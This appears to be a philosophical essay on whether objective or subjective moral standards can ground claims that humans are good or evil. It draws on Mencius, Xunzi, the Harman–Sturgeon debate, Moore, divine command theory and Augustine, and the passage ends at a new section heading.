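# Can objective or subjective standards support the claim that human beings are good or evil?

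## What is claimed when human beings are called good or evil

The claim that human beings are good or evil can be about individuals, most people, humanity as a whole, or human nature. Philosophers ask whether the facts about human conduct and character support such claims, and whether there is any standard of good and evil by which to judge people. The second question belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

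### Four claims

Most claims that human beings are good or evil resemble one of four examples: "Hitler was evil", "most people are morally bad", "humanity as a whole is morally bad" and "human beings are evil by nature". On most readings, none of these follows from another, although they sound like increasingly general versions of the same claim.

The first claim concerns one man's character, and it could be true even if everyone else in history had been kind. The second concerns how many people are bad. Assessing it requires deciding how bad a person must be to qualify and then counting the people who do, and the answer could change within a few generations. The third concerns humanity as a collective, which can do great harm through the small contributions of people who are individually no worse than careless. For example, each of a million motorists adds a trivial amount of smoke to a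 city's air, and the polluted air kills people. The fourth concerns what people have from birth, or what is essential to being human. People might overcome a bad nature or spoil a good one.

The verdicts also differ in whether they are about acts, character or nature. An act is a single event. Character is a lasting disposition to act, feel and choose in certain ways, and nature is what underlies character before upbringing and choice shape it. A decent person may do a cruel thing under orders, so evidence about acts supports a claim about character only with a further premise about how consistent the behaviour is. A claim about nature needs another premise, about how much of the behaviour comes from upbringing and circumstances.

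The word "evil" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) distinguishes a broad concept from a narrow one. In the broad sense, any bad state of affairs, wrong act or character flaw is an evil, even a toothache or a harmless lie. Writers who use this sense distinguish natural evils such as hurricanes, for which no agent is responsible, from moral evils, which result from someone's intentions or negligence. The narrow concept covers only the morally worst acts, characters and events, and it applies only to moral agents. The philosopher Marcus Singer called "evil" in this sense "the worst possible term of opprobrium imaginable", and Daniel Haybron thinks that no number of "very"s before "wrong" or "bad" can express the same meaning.

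People who say "Hitler was evil" almost always mean it in the narrow sense, because in the broad sense it would be a bizarre understatement. "Human beings are evil by nature", a version of which Immanuel Kant defended, is fairly easy to believe in the broad sense, which requires only that everybody starts life with some moral flaw. In the narrow sense it is an extraordinary claim, because it puts the whole species on a level with its torturers. A speaker can defend the broad claim and still leave an audience believing the narrow one.

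Even in the narrow sense, speakers use "evil" to mean different things. Some philosophers, including John Kekes, take an evil act to imply malevolence, while Claudia Card allows that people do evil from many motives, including good ones. Some speakers also mean that an evil person is beyond reform. Calling Hitler evil may therefore imply something about his motives or his capacity to change, depending on the speaker. Partly because of such confusion, evil-sceptics want to drop the concept. They keep "right", "wrong", "good" and "bad", so they can still call Hitler's crimes monstrously wrong.

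### Mencius and Xunzi

Each of the four claims combines a standard, which settles what counts as good or evil, with facts about what people do, want and feel, and why. Two historians who agree on every order that Hitler gave may still disagree about what makes a person evil. People may also share an idea of what a bad person is but disagree about how many there are. It can be hard to tell which kind of disagreement is going on. A good example is the dispute over human nature between two Confucian philosophers, Mencius in the fourth century BCE and Xunzi in the third.

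Mencius argued that human nature is good. In passage 2A6 of the *Mencius*, a collection of his conversations and sayings, he imagines someone who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. Anyone, he thinks, would feel alarm and pity. He rules out three selfish explanations for the feeling: a wish to get on good terms with the child's parents, a wish for praise from friends and neighbours, and dislike of the child's screams. Because the danger is sudden, the onlooker has no time to calculate. Mencius treats this pity as a seed that can grow into benevolence, as shame can grow into righteousness, deference into ritual propriety, and the sense of right and wrong into wisdom.

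Mencius's claim is about what everyone would feel, not what they would do, since someone could feel the pang and walk on. It may also not be purely factual, because he adds that anyone without the feeling could not be a person. If he means this as a prediction, a single onlooker who felt nothing would count against it. If he means it as a condition for being a person, no onlooker could count against it, and his description of the facts already includes part of his standard.

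Mencius also did not think that people generally develop their seeds of goodness. When a king spares an ox because he cannot bear its distress, Mencius tells him that this kindness has yet to reach his subjects, and that he could do better by them but will not. Mencius also expects common people without a secure livelihood to turn to crime, and he blames the ruler who lets this happen and then punishes them.

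In *The Nature of Man is Evil*, chapter 23 of the book that bears his name, Xunzi starts from the claim that people are born with a desire for gain, envy, and the appetites of eye and ear. Anyone who simply follows these inclinations ends up in strife and robbery, so people need teachers and laws as crooked wood needs steaming and bending. He also imagines taking away the ruler, the laws, the punishments and the rules of proper conduct. The strong would then rob the weak, the many would tear the few apart, and the country would be in disorder almost at once.

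His standard takes up a single sentence. In Wing-tsit Chan's 1963 translation, which Chou, in *Hsün Tzu on Evil*, excerpts at length, goodness means "true principles and peaceful order" and evil means "imbalance, violence, and disorder". The argument then runs:

1. Good is order, and bad is disorder.
2. A person's nature is what he has from birth, without learning or effort.
3. People who follow only what they have from birth produce disorder.
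4. So human nature is bad.

The first step is a standard, the second is a definition, and only the third is a claim of fact about people. Xunzi uses the standard against Mencius by asking why anyone would need sages or rules if human nature already had principle and order. This challenges only the view that people are orderly from birth, which Mencius did not hold. Another of Xunzi's arguments is weaker still. He says that people seek only what they lack, so their wish to be good shows that they are bad by nature, and he offers as evidence that the rich do not desire more wealth.

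Mencius and Xunzi agree on many of the facts. The same man might feel alarm for the child at the well, as in Mencius's example, and quarrel with his brother over the family property, which is one of Xunzi's own examples of natural feeling. Mencius describes a momentary reaction in someone who has nothing to lose by it, while Xunzi describes competition among people whom nothing restrains. Both also thought that everyone can become good but only some people do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi* makes clear. Xunzi even accepted the saying that anyone in the street can become a Yu, one of the legendary sage kings. He did distinguish what a person could become from what that person is able to do now, a distinction central to the blog post *Xunzi and Mencius Meld*. But he thought people get from one to the other through training and effort, and Mencius asked for effort as well.

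Mencius and Xunzi meant different things by *xing*, which translators render as "nature". For Mencius it meant the ideal state that a living thing reaches under the right conditions, or perhaps an inborn tendency towards that state, and by calling it good he meant that all human beings have the capacity to become good. For Xunzi it meant whatever is so by birth. His word for bad, *e*, is close to "detestable" and has little to do with evil as Augustine and later Christians understood it. A text from a tomb at Guodian, which scholars date to about 300 BCE, defines *xing* much as Xunzi did, so contemporaries may have found Mencius's usage the odd one.

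Tai's *Xunzi on Human Nature and Human Mind* narrows the gap between Mencius and Xunzi further by arguing that Xunzi did not think human nature bad all things considered. It turns bad if people indulge it, and on Tai's account indulging it involves a choice, because people act on what their minds approve. Xunzi's example is a person who wants to live more than anything yet approves of dying. Order and disorder therefore depend on what the mind approves rather than on the desires themselves. If Tai is right, Mencius and Xunzi made conditional claims that could easily both be true. Mencius thought that people become good if they cultivate what they have from birth, and Xunzi thought that they become bad if they merely follow it.

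Robins (2002), in *The Development of Xunzi's Theory of Xing*, observes that Mencius and Xunzi could have meant different things by *xing* ("nature") and still have disagreed in substance. That disagreement is most likely about moral education. Mencius told people to look inwards, to the beginnings of virtue in the heart, while Xunzi told them to look to teachers and the rituals of the sages. Whether someone without good models would get far by looking inwards is a question of fact that a definition of "nature" cannot settle.

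Mencius and Xunzi also judged goodness by different standards. In *The meaning of Good in Xunzi*, Shibuya finds that Xunzi treated goodness in individuals and goodness in society as continuous, so that nobody can assess one without the other. Mencius, by contrast, could credit the onlooker at the well with something good before any social order resulted from it. Still, the two disagreed about people much less than "human nature is good" and "human nature is bad" suggest. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from what they meant by "good" and "nature".

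It is uncertain how firmly Xunzi held the thesis that *xing* is bad. Robins notes that the claim appears in only one chapter of the book, and concludes that Xunzi did make it but later gave it up in favour of an account of artifice, meaning the traits that people acquire through their own conscious effort. Zhou Chicheng argues that Xunzi did not write the chapter, though its authorship does not affect the merit of its argument.

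Even if everyone accepted the definition of good as order, they could still disagree about whether order is good because of how things are or because people want it. Specialists disagree sharply about Xunzi's answer. In one passage he describes the Way, the pattern that people ought to follow, as what people regard as the Way, and some scholars conclude that he thought human beings had constructed it. But elsewhere he compares the rituals to markers that show the treacherous spots at a river crossing, and such markers can be in the wrong place.

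### Objective, subjective and relative

A standard is objective if it holds independently of what any person or group thinks or feels, and subjective if it depends on such attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond that is made of carbon and is worth $1,000. If everyone believed the diamond was not carbon, they would all be wrong, but if everyone thought it was worth more, it would be worth more. Both the composition and the price are facts that a jeweller can know, so a subjective standard need not be arbitrary or unknowable.

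If the Nazis had won the war and permanently persuaded everyone that Hitler was a benefactor, he would still have been evil by an objective standard, just as the diamond would still have been carbon. He would not have been evil by a standard that consisted of people's actual attitudes. This test doesn't detect every subjective standard, though. Some subjectivists appeal to the attitudes people would have if they knew all the facts and thought clearly, and by that standard everyone alive might be wrong. The standard still depends on attitudes, but nobody need actually have them.

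A standard can depend on somebody's mind without being subjective. Whether a fatal push was murder or an accident depends on what the person who pushed intended, and whether an act was cruel depends partly on the pain it caused. If this kind of dependence made a standard subjective, hardly anyone could believe in objective morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions this as a reason some philosophers prefer to define realism without the word "objective".

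Distinguishing a standard from the facts it judges removes most of the difficulty in applying an objective standard to states of mind. Intentions and pains are among those facts, and an objective standard must be independent only of anyone's attitude to the verdict. Hitler's hatred of Jews was a state of mind, and it bears on whether he was evil. A realist adds that such hatred counts against a man whether or not he or anyone else thinks so. The wrongdoer who sincerely believes he is doing right is a harder case. If sincerity lessens blame, his own moral opinion affects the verdict. But that opinion counts as one more fact about him, and the principle that sincerity lessens blame might hold whatever he thinks of the principle.

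Whether moral standards vary is a separate question from whether they depend on what people think. A relativist holds that a moral claim is true only relative to a person, a group or a moral framework. An absolutist denies this, and either view can go with an objective standard. Suppose someone believes that different values and duties apply to different castes because that is simply how the universe is. The encyclopedia entry treats this as relativism with an objective basis, since what is wrong varies with the group but not with anyone's opinion. An absolutist might object that such duties are no more relative than the special duties of a doctor, but the case still shows that the two questions are different. Conversely, someone might hold that an act is wrong if a perfectly informed and impartial spectator would disapprove of it. That standard is the same for everybody but depends on an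 attitude.

In practice, most relativists do attribute the variation to people's attitudes, so the two distinctions are easy to confuse. According to the same entry, many studies of whether ordinary people believe in objective morality seem to have measured whether they believe in absolute morality instead.

### The main positions

The table sets out what each of the main positions implies for the first of the four claims.

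| Position | What settles good and evil | What its holder makes of "Hitler was evil" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Objective moral facts | True, whatever anyone thinks of him |
| Constructivism | What follows from the standpoint or procedure of a reasoning agent | True if sound reasoning from that standpoint condemns him |
| Subjectivism | People's actual or idealised attitudes | True if the relevant people condemn him, or would do so on reflection |
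| Relativism | The standard of some person, group or framework | True relative to most frameworks, perhaps false relative to a Nazi one |
| Expressivism | No moral fact, since moral claims express attitudes | Expresses condemnation, which the expressivist can share |
| Error theory | Nothing | Not true, because nobody has the property of being evil |

The rows overlap in places. A subjectivist who holds that each society's attitudes determine what is true for that society is also a relativist, and some authors use "subjectivism" only for the narrower thesis that a speaker who calls stealing wrong is reporting their own disapproval. The realist's entry also assumes it is objectively true that human beings are good or evil. Realism implies that some moral claims are objectively true, but a realist could consistently deny that this claim is one of them, for instance by being an evil-sceptic.

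The positions also differ on what it means to ground the claim. For those in the first four rows, it means finding what makes the claim true. An expressivist asks whether the condemnation is warranted, without looking for a fact that makes the claim true. An error theorist can accept everything historians have established about Hitler's crimes and still hold that the moral claim is untrue.

Realism is the most popular of these views among professional philosophers, though not overwhelmingly. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world on 100 questions. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show 62 per cent accepting or leaning towards moral realism, 26 per cent accepting or leaning towards anti-realism, and 13 per cent giving some other answer.

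Of these respondents, 1,024 answered a more detailed question. Naturalist realism, the view that objective moral facts exist and fit within the world that science describes, was favoured by 32 per cent. Non-naturalism, the view that such facts exist but do not fit within that world, was favoured by 27 per cent. Support was 21 per cent for constructivism, 11 per cent for expressivism and 5 per cent for error theory, while 18 per cent gave another answer. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because respondents could pick more than one view.

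Subjectivism and relativism were not among the options, so their supporters may have chosen constructivism or "other". The labels probably affected the answers as well. On a separate question, 21 per cent leaned towards non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments do not aim at truth. That is about twice the share for expressivism, its best-known form, although the two questions had different sets of respondents. Moral realism is also a view only about the standard, and a philosopher who accepts it may think well or badly of the people it applies to.

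## Moral realism: people are good or evil whatever anyone thinks

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true and that nobody's attitudes make them true. Their best argument is that all of humanity could approve of an atrocity and be wrong. Something close to this has happened. Slavery is a very old institution, but vigorous and fairly widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, as the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon points out in a passage that Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) quotes. The slaves presumably objected all along, so approval was never unanimous, but the argument needs only a small stretch of the imagination:

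1. If people's attitudes settled what is wrong, slavery would have been acceptable in any society where everyone approved of it.
2. Slavery would have been wrong even there.
3. So people's attitudes do not settle what is wrong.

Realists think the first abolitionists noticed something about slavery that their neighbours had missed. If prevailing opinion were the standard, the abolitionists would have been mistaken until most people agreed with them, which realists find far less plausible.

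The argument works well against anyone who thinks that actual opinion is the standard. It works less well against subjectivists who appeal to the attitudes people would have if they knew all the facts, since people who approve of slavery might stop if they understood what a slave's life is like. The realist then has to imagine people who know all the facts and still approve. But an expressivist can agree that slavery would still be wrong in that case, because a person can have and express an attitude that condemns slavery everywhere, including where everyone approves of it.

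It is also unclear how much weight the intuition behind the second step should carry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral anti-realism gives an example from physics. Most people expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving, but this doesn't count against Newtonian physics, which predicts that the ball will go straight. The entry adds that common sense may not be uniformly realist. For instance, people seem unwilling to defer to experts on moral questions, which would be odd if they thought of morality as a body of facts like any other.

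Realism also has a drawback. If all of humanity could be wrong about slavery, it could also be wrong to think Hitler was evil. The same entry notes a tension between wanting moral facts to be objective and wanting a guarantee that we can know them. A physicist who doubts Newton can fire the ball and watch where it goes. It is much harder to say how anyone could check whether Hitler was evil, and the best-known modern dispute about realism is over whether such a check is possible at all.

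### Does Hitler's depravity explain anything?

In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the philosopher Gilbert Harman compares two observers. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else sees children setting fire to a cat and thinks this is wrong. We have to suppose there was a proton to explain the physicist's thought, but we can explain the onlooker's by supposing only that he saw what the children were doing and already disapproved of cruelty to animals. Whether the act really was wrong seems to make no difference to that explanation.

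Harman is asking about the event of someone's thinking a thing, and what brought it about. The principle that cruelty is wrong might explain why burning a cat is wrong, but that does not explain why anybody thinks so. Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Institutions*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Apart from beliefs about which judgments she has made, a person is justified in believing only what belongs to the best explanation of her making the judgments she makes.
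2. Moral propositions do not belong to the best explanation of those judgments.
3. So she is not justified in believing any moral proposition.

If this is right, historians who call Hitler evil have evidence about Hitler and about their own moral outlook, but none about evil. Harman did not accept this conclusion. According to *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* (Cline, 2015), he thought that moral properties were identical to certain descriptive properties, which do explain things.

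Sturgeon's reply, "Moral Explanations" (1985), accepts that belief in moral facts is justified only if they explain something, and gives examples in which they seem to. One is that Hitler ordered the deaths of millions because he was morally depraved. Another concerns Midshipman Selim Woodworth, who was supposed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, settlers stranded in the snow of the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47. Woodworth arranged his own comforts instead of organising an effective search, and the proposed explanation is that he was "no damned good".

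Sturgeon proposes a test to show that such explanations are genuine, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sturgeon, “Moral Explanations”* sets out. If an assumption is irrelevant to why something happened, then the event should still have happened, and we should still be able to explain it, even if the assumption were false. To apply the test, we ask what would have happened if Hitler had not been depraved.

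The answer depends on supervenience, the principle that two people who are alike in every natural respect, including their psychology, cannot differ morally. To imagine a Hitler who was not depraved, we therefore have to imagine him without the racism, paranoia and self-aggrandisement. That man would not have given the orders, and we would probably not have thought him depraved. Hitler's depravity therefore passes the test as part of the explanation both of what he did and of our opinion of him. Similarly, if the children had not been doing wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and the onlooker would not have objected. Sturgeon allows that some cases fail the test. A man who hates children, and assumes that any child having fun is doing wrong, would have condemned them whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of the act does not help to explain his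 judgment.

Harman might have meant a different test, in which everything natural about Hitler stays the same, including every order and every motive, and only the moral fact changes. We would still think him depraved, so the moral fact seems not to explain our belief. Sturgeon concedes this but replies that physics is in the same position. If the vapour trail were the same but physicists were badly wrong about what such trails indicate, and no proton was there, the physicist would still have thought, "There goes a proton." Moral and physical facts both pass the first version of the test and both fail the second, so Harman has found no special problem with ethics.

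Pust objects that the onlooker's thought is about one particular act, the burning of the cat, while Sturgeon tests it by asking about a different act. If we instead suppose that the same act was not wrong, we suppose something impossible, given supervenience. On the usual account of such conditionals, anything follows from an impossible supposition, so the test is uninformative. Pust adds that supervenience is itself a necessary truth that could hardly be part of a causal explanation of anyone's judgments. Sturgeon has therefore relied on a belief that fails the requirement he set out to meet.

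Another, simpler worry is that goodness and depravity may accompany the causes of events without causing anything themselves. If a flash of lightning had been fainter, the thunder would probably have been quieter, but the light doesn't cause the noise. One electrical discharge causes both. In the same way, Hitler's hatreds may have produced his orders and also made it true that he was depraved, while the depravity itself caused nothing. Other teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of Charles, who believes that Alice is good because she kept her word when that was hard to do. Her keeping her word seems to explain his belief completely, which leaves nothing for her goodness to explain.

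This is more or less Harman's answer. Hitler did what he did because of what he believed and wanted, and calling him depraved adds nothing to that explanation. Sturgeon responds that his depravity consisted in those beliefs and desires. Similarly, Woodworth was no damned good because he was vain, indecisive, unwilling to keep his commitments and indifferent to the people he was meant to save, so his traits and his badness are not competing explanations. Pomona College presents the two as identical, much as water is H2O, an identity that people discovered rather than stipulated. Cline attributes a weaker claim to Sturgeon and his allies, the Cornell realists. On this view, the traits make up Woodworth's badness, but other people can be bad in other ways, just as creatures with different nervous systems can all feel pain. Either way, anyone who rejects depravity because beliefs and desires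 already explain Hitler's orders may have to reject beliefs and desires too, since events in the brain presumably also explain the orders.

Leiter (2001), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, thinks both sides have wrongly asked whether moral facts are relevant to an explanation. They should ask whether moral facts belong to the best explanation, because the realist's argument entitles us to believe only in what that explanation includes. He judges explanations by how many kinds of fact they cover and how few assumptions they need, and he thinks psychological explanations do better on both counts. His own candidates are Freud's theory of conscience, which is a shaky choice, and evolutionary accounts of altruism, but the argument does not depend on either. Any good psychological theory of why people act and judge as they do would also explain a great deal else, whereas empirical researchers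 have done without moral facts. Cline reports that Leiter thinks saying Hitler "was depraved" merely restates what needs explaining.

Viggiano (2007), in *Moral Explanations and Ethical Naturalism*, regards the same feature of the example as a point in its favour. People usually learn what Hitler did and infer that depravity caused it, as a physicist infers a proton from its trail, rather than working out that he was depraved from a list of his psychological traits. This seems a fair description of how people reason, but the inference is only as good as the explanation it relies on. If "depraved" just means "the kind of person who does terrible things", then saying that Hitler did terrible things because he was depraved explains no more than saying that a pill sends people to sleep because it has sleep-inducing powers.

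Hitler's depravity is a real explanation only if it gives us information that his deeds do not. It gives us a little, for instance that he would probably have done other terrible things given the chance. But his hatred of Jews and his belief that they were conspiring against Germany let us predict whom he would attack and identify what would have had to change for him to stop. Cline makes the same point about Mother Teresa. Her selfless charity explains her Nobel Prize much better than her goodness does, because there are many ways of being good, and most very good people don't win one.

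Cline contrasts thick moral concepts, such as "cruel" and "selfish", which describe as well as evaluate, with thin ones, such as "good" and "wrong", which do little but evaluate. Explanations that use thick concepts are often excellent. For example, it is hard to deny that racial oppression caused protest in apartheid South Africa. Leiter would say that the perception of injustice caused the protest, but people presumably perceived oppression because it existed.

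Cline grants all this but denies that it helps the Cornell realists. He adopts the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen's view that thick words are descriptive in meaning, and that speakers who use them convey an evaluation only because they and their listeners already share it. On this view, someone who claims that greed is good has a moral failing but has not misunderstood the word "greed". If so, a person could agree that selfishness causes starvation without agreeing that selfishness is bad, and no good explanation of this kind would be a moral one. Cline admits that Väyrynen's view is controversial. A realist can also avoid the problem by identifying badness with certain descriptive properties, but doing so gives up what is distinctive about Cornell realism.

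Sturgeon defends realism well but offers little argument for it. People who already think Hitler was depraved can reasonably go on thinking that his depravity helped to cause the Holocaust, but someone who doubted that anyone is depraved could explain the same events without calling Hitler depraved.

If we should accept moral facts only when they explain something, the four claims are hypotheses of very different quality. "Hitler was evil" is a fairly good one. "Most people are morally bad" has to explain ordinary wrongdoing better than pressure, ignorance and bad institutions do, and "humanity as a whole is morally bad" has to explain collective harm better than the incentives people face. "Human beings are evil by nature" is the weakest, because a nature that everyone shares cannot explain differences between people. Sturgeon asks why opposition to slavery arose mainly in Britain, France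 and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America, and answers that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier slavery in Latin America. Human nature was the same in both places, so at most it could explain why there is some cruelty everywhere.

### Moral facts outside nature

Sturgeon and his allies are naturalists. Some other naturalists follow Aristotle and base the standard on human flourishing. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts lie outside the world that science describes. The classic argument for their view is G. E. Moore's open question argument, from *Principia Ethica* (1903).

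Suppose "bad" simply meant "cruel". Then "He is cruel, but is he bad?" would mean the same as "He is bad, but is he bad?", which is not a real question. But the first appears to be a real question, even if the answer is obvious, so "bad" and "cruel" do not mean the same thing. Moore made this kind of argument against definitions of "good", such as "pleasant" or "what we desire to desire", and he thought that every definition in natural terms would fail in the same way. He concluded that goodness is a simple, indefinable property that is not part of the natural world.

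"Cruel" is an awkward example because many philosophers think the word already contains a condemnation. If it does, the question may be closed, but then "cruel" is not a purely natural description. When we replace it with a neutral description, such as "he enjoys hurting people who cannot hit back", the question is open again.

The problem with Moore's argument is that it draws a conclusion about properties from the meanings of words. Sturgeon (2006), in *Ethical naturalism*, objects that two expressions can refer to the same property without having the same meaning. "This is water, but is it H2O?" was an open question until chemists answered it, even though water had always been H2O. So badness could be a natural property even if no definition of "bad" ever sounds right. Moore's argument does seem to show that nobody can infer that Hitler was evil from a complete psychological description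 of him just by knowing what the words mean. Naturalists and non-naturalists disagree about what else the inference requires.

Non-natural facts would presumably fail Harman's requirement, because few non-naturalists think such facts cause anything. The usual response is to reject the requirement. According to Pust, the principle that we may believe only what helps to explain our judgments does not itself help to explain them, so by its own standard nobody is justified in believing it. *Moral Explanation* (2021) similarly denies that observations support only what explains them. This denial is plausible even outside ethics, since dark clouds are good evidence that it will rain this afternoon, although the rain does not explain the clouds.

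David Enoch offers a positive argument for moral realism in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). We believe in electrons because we need them to explain things. Enoch thinks we also need normative truths, meaning truths about what we ought to do or have reason to do, when we deliberate. A woman deciding whether to report her brother to the police is trying to find out what she should do, and she can hardly suppose that whatever she picks will be right because she picked it. Since nobody can stop deliberating altogether, Enoch argues, we are as entitled to believe in what deliberation requires as in what explanation requires.

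One objection is that needing to believe something doesn't make it true. Enoch replies that one could say the same about explanation, and some philosophers of science do. Leiter mentions Bas van Fraassen, who asks why our best explanation of something should be the true one. But theories that mention electrons have a record of predicting the results of experiments, whereas the woman might deliberate just as well if she were wrong to think her question has an answer. And even if there are truths about what people should do, it doesn't follow that anyone is evil for failing to do it.

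Enoch's second argument is closer to the case of universal approval. If two friends spending an afternoon together disagree about whether to see a film or play tennis, neither should simply insist, and tossing a coin would be fair. But if one wants to go to a dogfight and the other thinks dogfights are wrong, the second has no duty to toss a coin. Enoch concludes that moral disagreements are not conflicts of preference, because we should not treat them as if they were. This counts against the cruder forms of subjectivism. A more careful subjectivist could reply that some preferences are so strong that nobody should have to compromise on them, but that seems to make the case against dogfights depend on how strongly somebody minds them.

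If moral facts cause nothing, it is hard to explain how anyone could know about them. Schechter discusses this problem in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics* as the reliability challenge. Realists seem unable to explain satisfactorily how people are right about morality as often as realists suppose. Moral disagreement and evolution make the challenge harder to meet. J. L. Mackie also thought that objective values would be too strange to exist.

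In "The Moral Fixed Points" (2014), Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau try to make moral knowledge less mysterious by arguing that some substantive moral claims are conceptual truths, which people can know by understanding the concepts. One is that it is wrong, at least other things being equal, to kill a fellow person for recreation. Another is that it is wrong to break a promise someone is relying on merely because keeping it would be inconvenient. If a society's supreme rules concerned which foot to put forward first and did not mention killing, honesty or help, we would probably doubt that they were a morality at all. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think that any moral system for creatures like us has to include these fixed points, and that anyone who denies them has an imperfect grasp of what "wrong" means.

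An error theorist can reply that even if it is a conceptual truth that witches have magical powers, it does not follow that there are any witches. Perhaps it likewise follows from the concept of wrongness only that if anything is wrong, killing for fun is. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau want to show that killing for fun is in fact wrong, and it isn't obvious that this could follow from a concept. Their view also fits badly with Moore's argument. "It is killing for fun, but is it wrong?" sounds about as open as Moore's own questions. If it can still be a conceptual truth that such killing is wrong, then the fact that a question sounds open is poor evidence against naturalism.

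To get from the fixed points to "Hitler was evil", we need only a principle about how such crimes reflect on the person who commits them. The fixed points give much less support to the other three claims. Rules that nobody can reject without misunderstanding the word "wrong" are likely to be undemanding, and most people never kill for fun. Many do break promises for convenience, but only a harsh further principle would make them bad people for it. A non-naturalist who wants to condemn most of humanity needs more demanding principles, such as a strict duty to help strangers in poverty. Competent speakers dispute these principles, and non-naturalism doesn't settle whether they are true.

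### God as the standard

Many people take God to be the objective standard of good and evil. In the simplest version of this view, divine command theory, an act is wrong because God forbids it. Right and wrong then don't depend on what human beings think, so all of humanity could be wrong about an atrocity. But they do depend on God's will, and if God is a person, that means they depend on what one person wants. Whether the theory is a form of realism depends on whether realism rules out dependence on anyone's attitudes, including God's, or only on human attitudes.

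Plato raised the difficulty long before Christianity, in his dialogue *Euthyphro*. Socrates meets a man who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer and is confident that piety requires it. Socrates asks him whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. In modern terms, the question is whether God forbids cruelty because it is wrong, or whether cruelty is wrong because God forbids it.

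If cruelty is wrong only because God forbids it, then God had no moral reason to forbid it and could have made it a duty by commanding it. Realists deny that humanity can make an atrocity right by approving of it, but on this view God could. "God is good" would also mean little more than that God lives up to his own wishes. If God forbids cruelty because it is wrong, these problems disappear, but then cruelty is wrong independently of God, and believers and atheists are looking for the same standard.

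The philosopher Robert Adams tries to avoid both outcomes by treating goodness and obligation separately. In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), he argues that God himself is the standard of goodness, and that other things are good to the extent that they resemble God in the right way. He holds that obligations come only from the commands of a loving God. A loving God would not command cruelty for its own sake, and if some powerful being did command it, nobody would have a duty to obey. On this view, the standard of goodness is not independent of God, and his commands are not arbitrary because they come from a good character.

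Adams holds that being wrong is the same property as being contrary to God's commands, much as water is H2O. He does not claim that the two phrases have the same meaning, so an atheist can use the word "wrong" correctly and recognise wrong acts. This also protects the theory from Moore's open-question argument, since "God forbids it, but is it wrong?" can be an open question even if the property is the same.

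A critic can ask the old question again, this time about God's character. Is love good because God is loving, or is God good because love is good? Adams can answer that explanations have to stop somewhere, just as someone who thinks pleasure is the only good can't explain further what makes it good. That reply is reasonable, but a non-naturalist can also stop explaining at the badness of cruelty, without needing God to exist.

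If Adams is right, "Hitler was evil" is easy to support, since Hitler set himself against much of what a loving God would want. Adams's theory provides a standard for judging the other three claims but doesn't settle them. It gives some reason for a kinder view, because human beings resemble God in some respects, and this gives their lives value however badly they behave. A believer who wants to condemn the whole species needs a further claim about human beings, and the most influential one in Western Christianity is Augustine's.

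### Augustine on inherited sin

Augustine, who wrote in the late fourth and early fifth centuries, needed to explain how evil could exist in a world made by a good God. He held that evil is a privation, the lack of something that ought to be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kinds and Origins of Evil* explains that what ought to be there depends on the kind of thing. Blindness is a privation in a dog because dogs should be able to see, but the inability to speak is not. In Augustine's view, everything God created, including human nature, is good as he created it.

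According to the same entry, Augustine believed that Adam's original choice then damaged that nature, and that everyone since has been born strongly inclined to do wrong and already deserving infinite punishment. On this view, "Human beings are evil by nature" is false if "nature" means what God created and true if it means the condition in which people are born. Much the same ambiguity divided Mencius and Xunzi.

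Augustine's doctrine of original sin implies that all people are morally bad, not just most, and it supports a verdict on humanity as a whole. But it supports these claims mainly in the broad sense of "evil". It condemns both Hitler and the children he murdered as descendants of Adam, so Augustine would have to look at what Hitler did to say what set him apart.

Augustine's claim that people are inclined to wrongdoing from birth is partly empirical. In the *Confessions* he describes a baby, too young to talk, who turned pale with jealousy on seeing another infant at the breast. At best this is evidence of an early inclination to wrongdoing, and the pity that Mencius describes would be evidence of an inclination to good, but no observation of babies could show that they deserve punishment.

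That claim depends on Augustine's view that all of humanity was somehow present in Adam and sinned with him. He found support in a Latin translation of Paul's letter to the Romans, which he read as saying that all sinned "in" Adam. Most modern translators think the Greek means "because all sinned". Without a link like this between Adam and his descendants, the doctrine seems to blame people for what someone else did, which many realists would call unjust by any objective standard. Augustine could reply that God's justice is beyond human understanding, but that raises the Euthyphro question again. If God's verdict makes inherited guilt just, he could justly have condemned newborn babies for anything or nothing. If his justice is anything like what people mean by the word, it is hard to see what babies have done to deserve condemnation.

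Jews and Muslims generally accept a divine standard without accepting inherited guilt. So do most Eastern Orthodox Christians, who think that people inherit death and weakness from Adam but not his guilt. They disagree with Augustine about Adam, inheritance and what a newborn can deserve. If realism is true, one side is objectively right about this, but we can't work out which from realism alone.

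## Standards drawn from human nature and from reason

Two philosophical traditions look for an objective standard without relying on God or on facts outside nature. Aristotelians take it from the way human beings live, much as a gardener judges a rose's health by the way roses live. Immanuel Kant took it from reason and thought it applied to any creature that can think about what to do. The Aristotelian standard makes it nearly impossible for human beings to be evil by nature, while Kant's implies that all of them are. The two sides could reach these opposite conclusions even if they agreed about everything people do.

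### Good knives and good men

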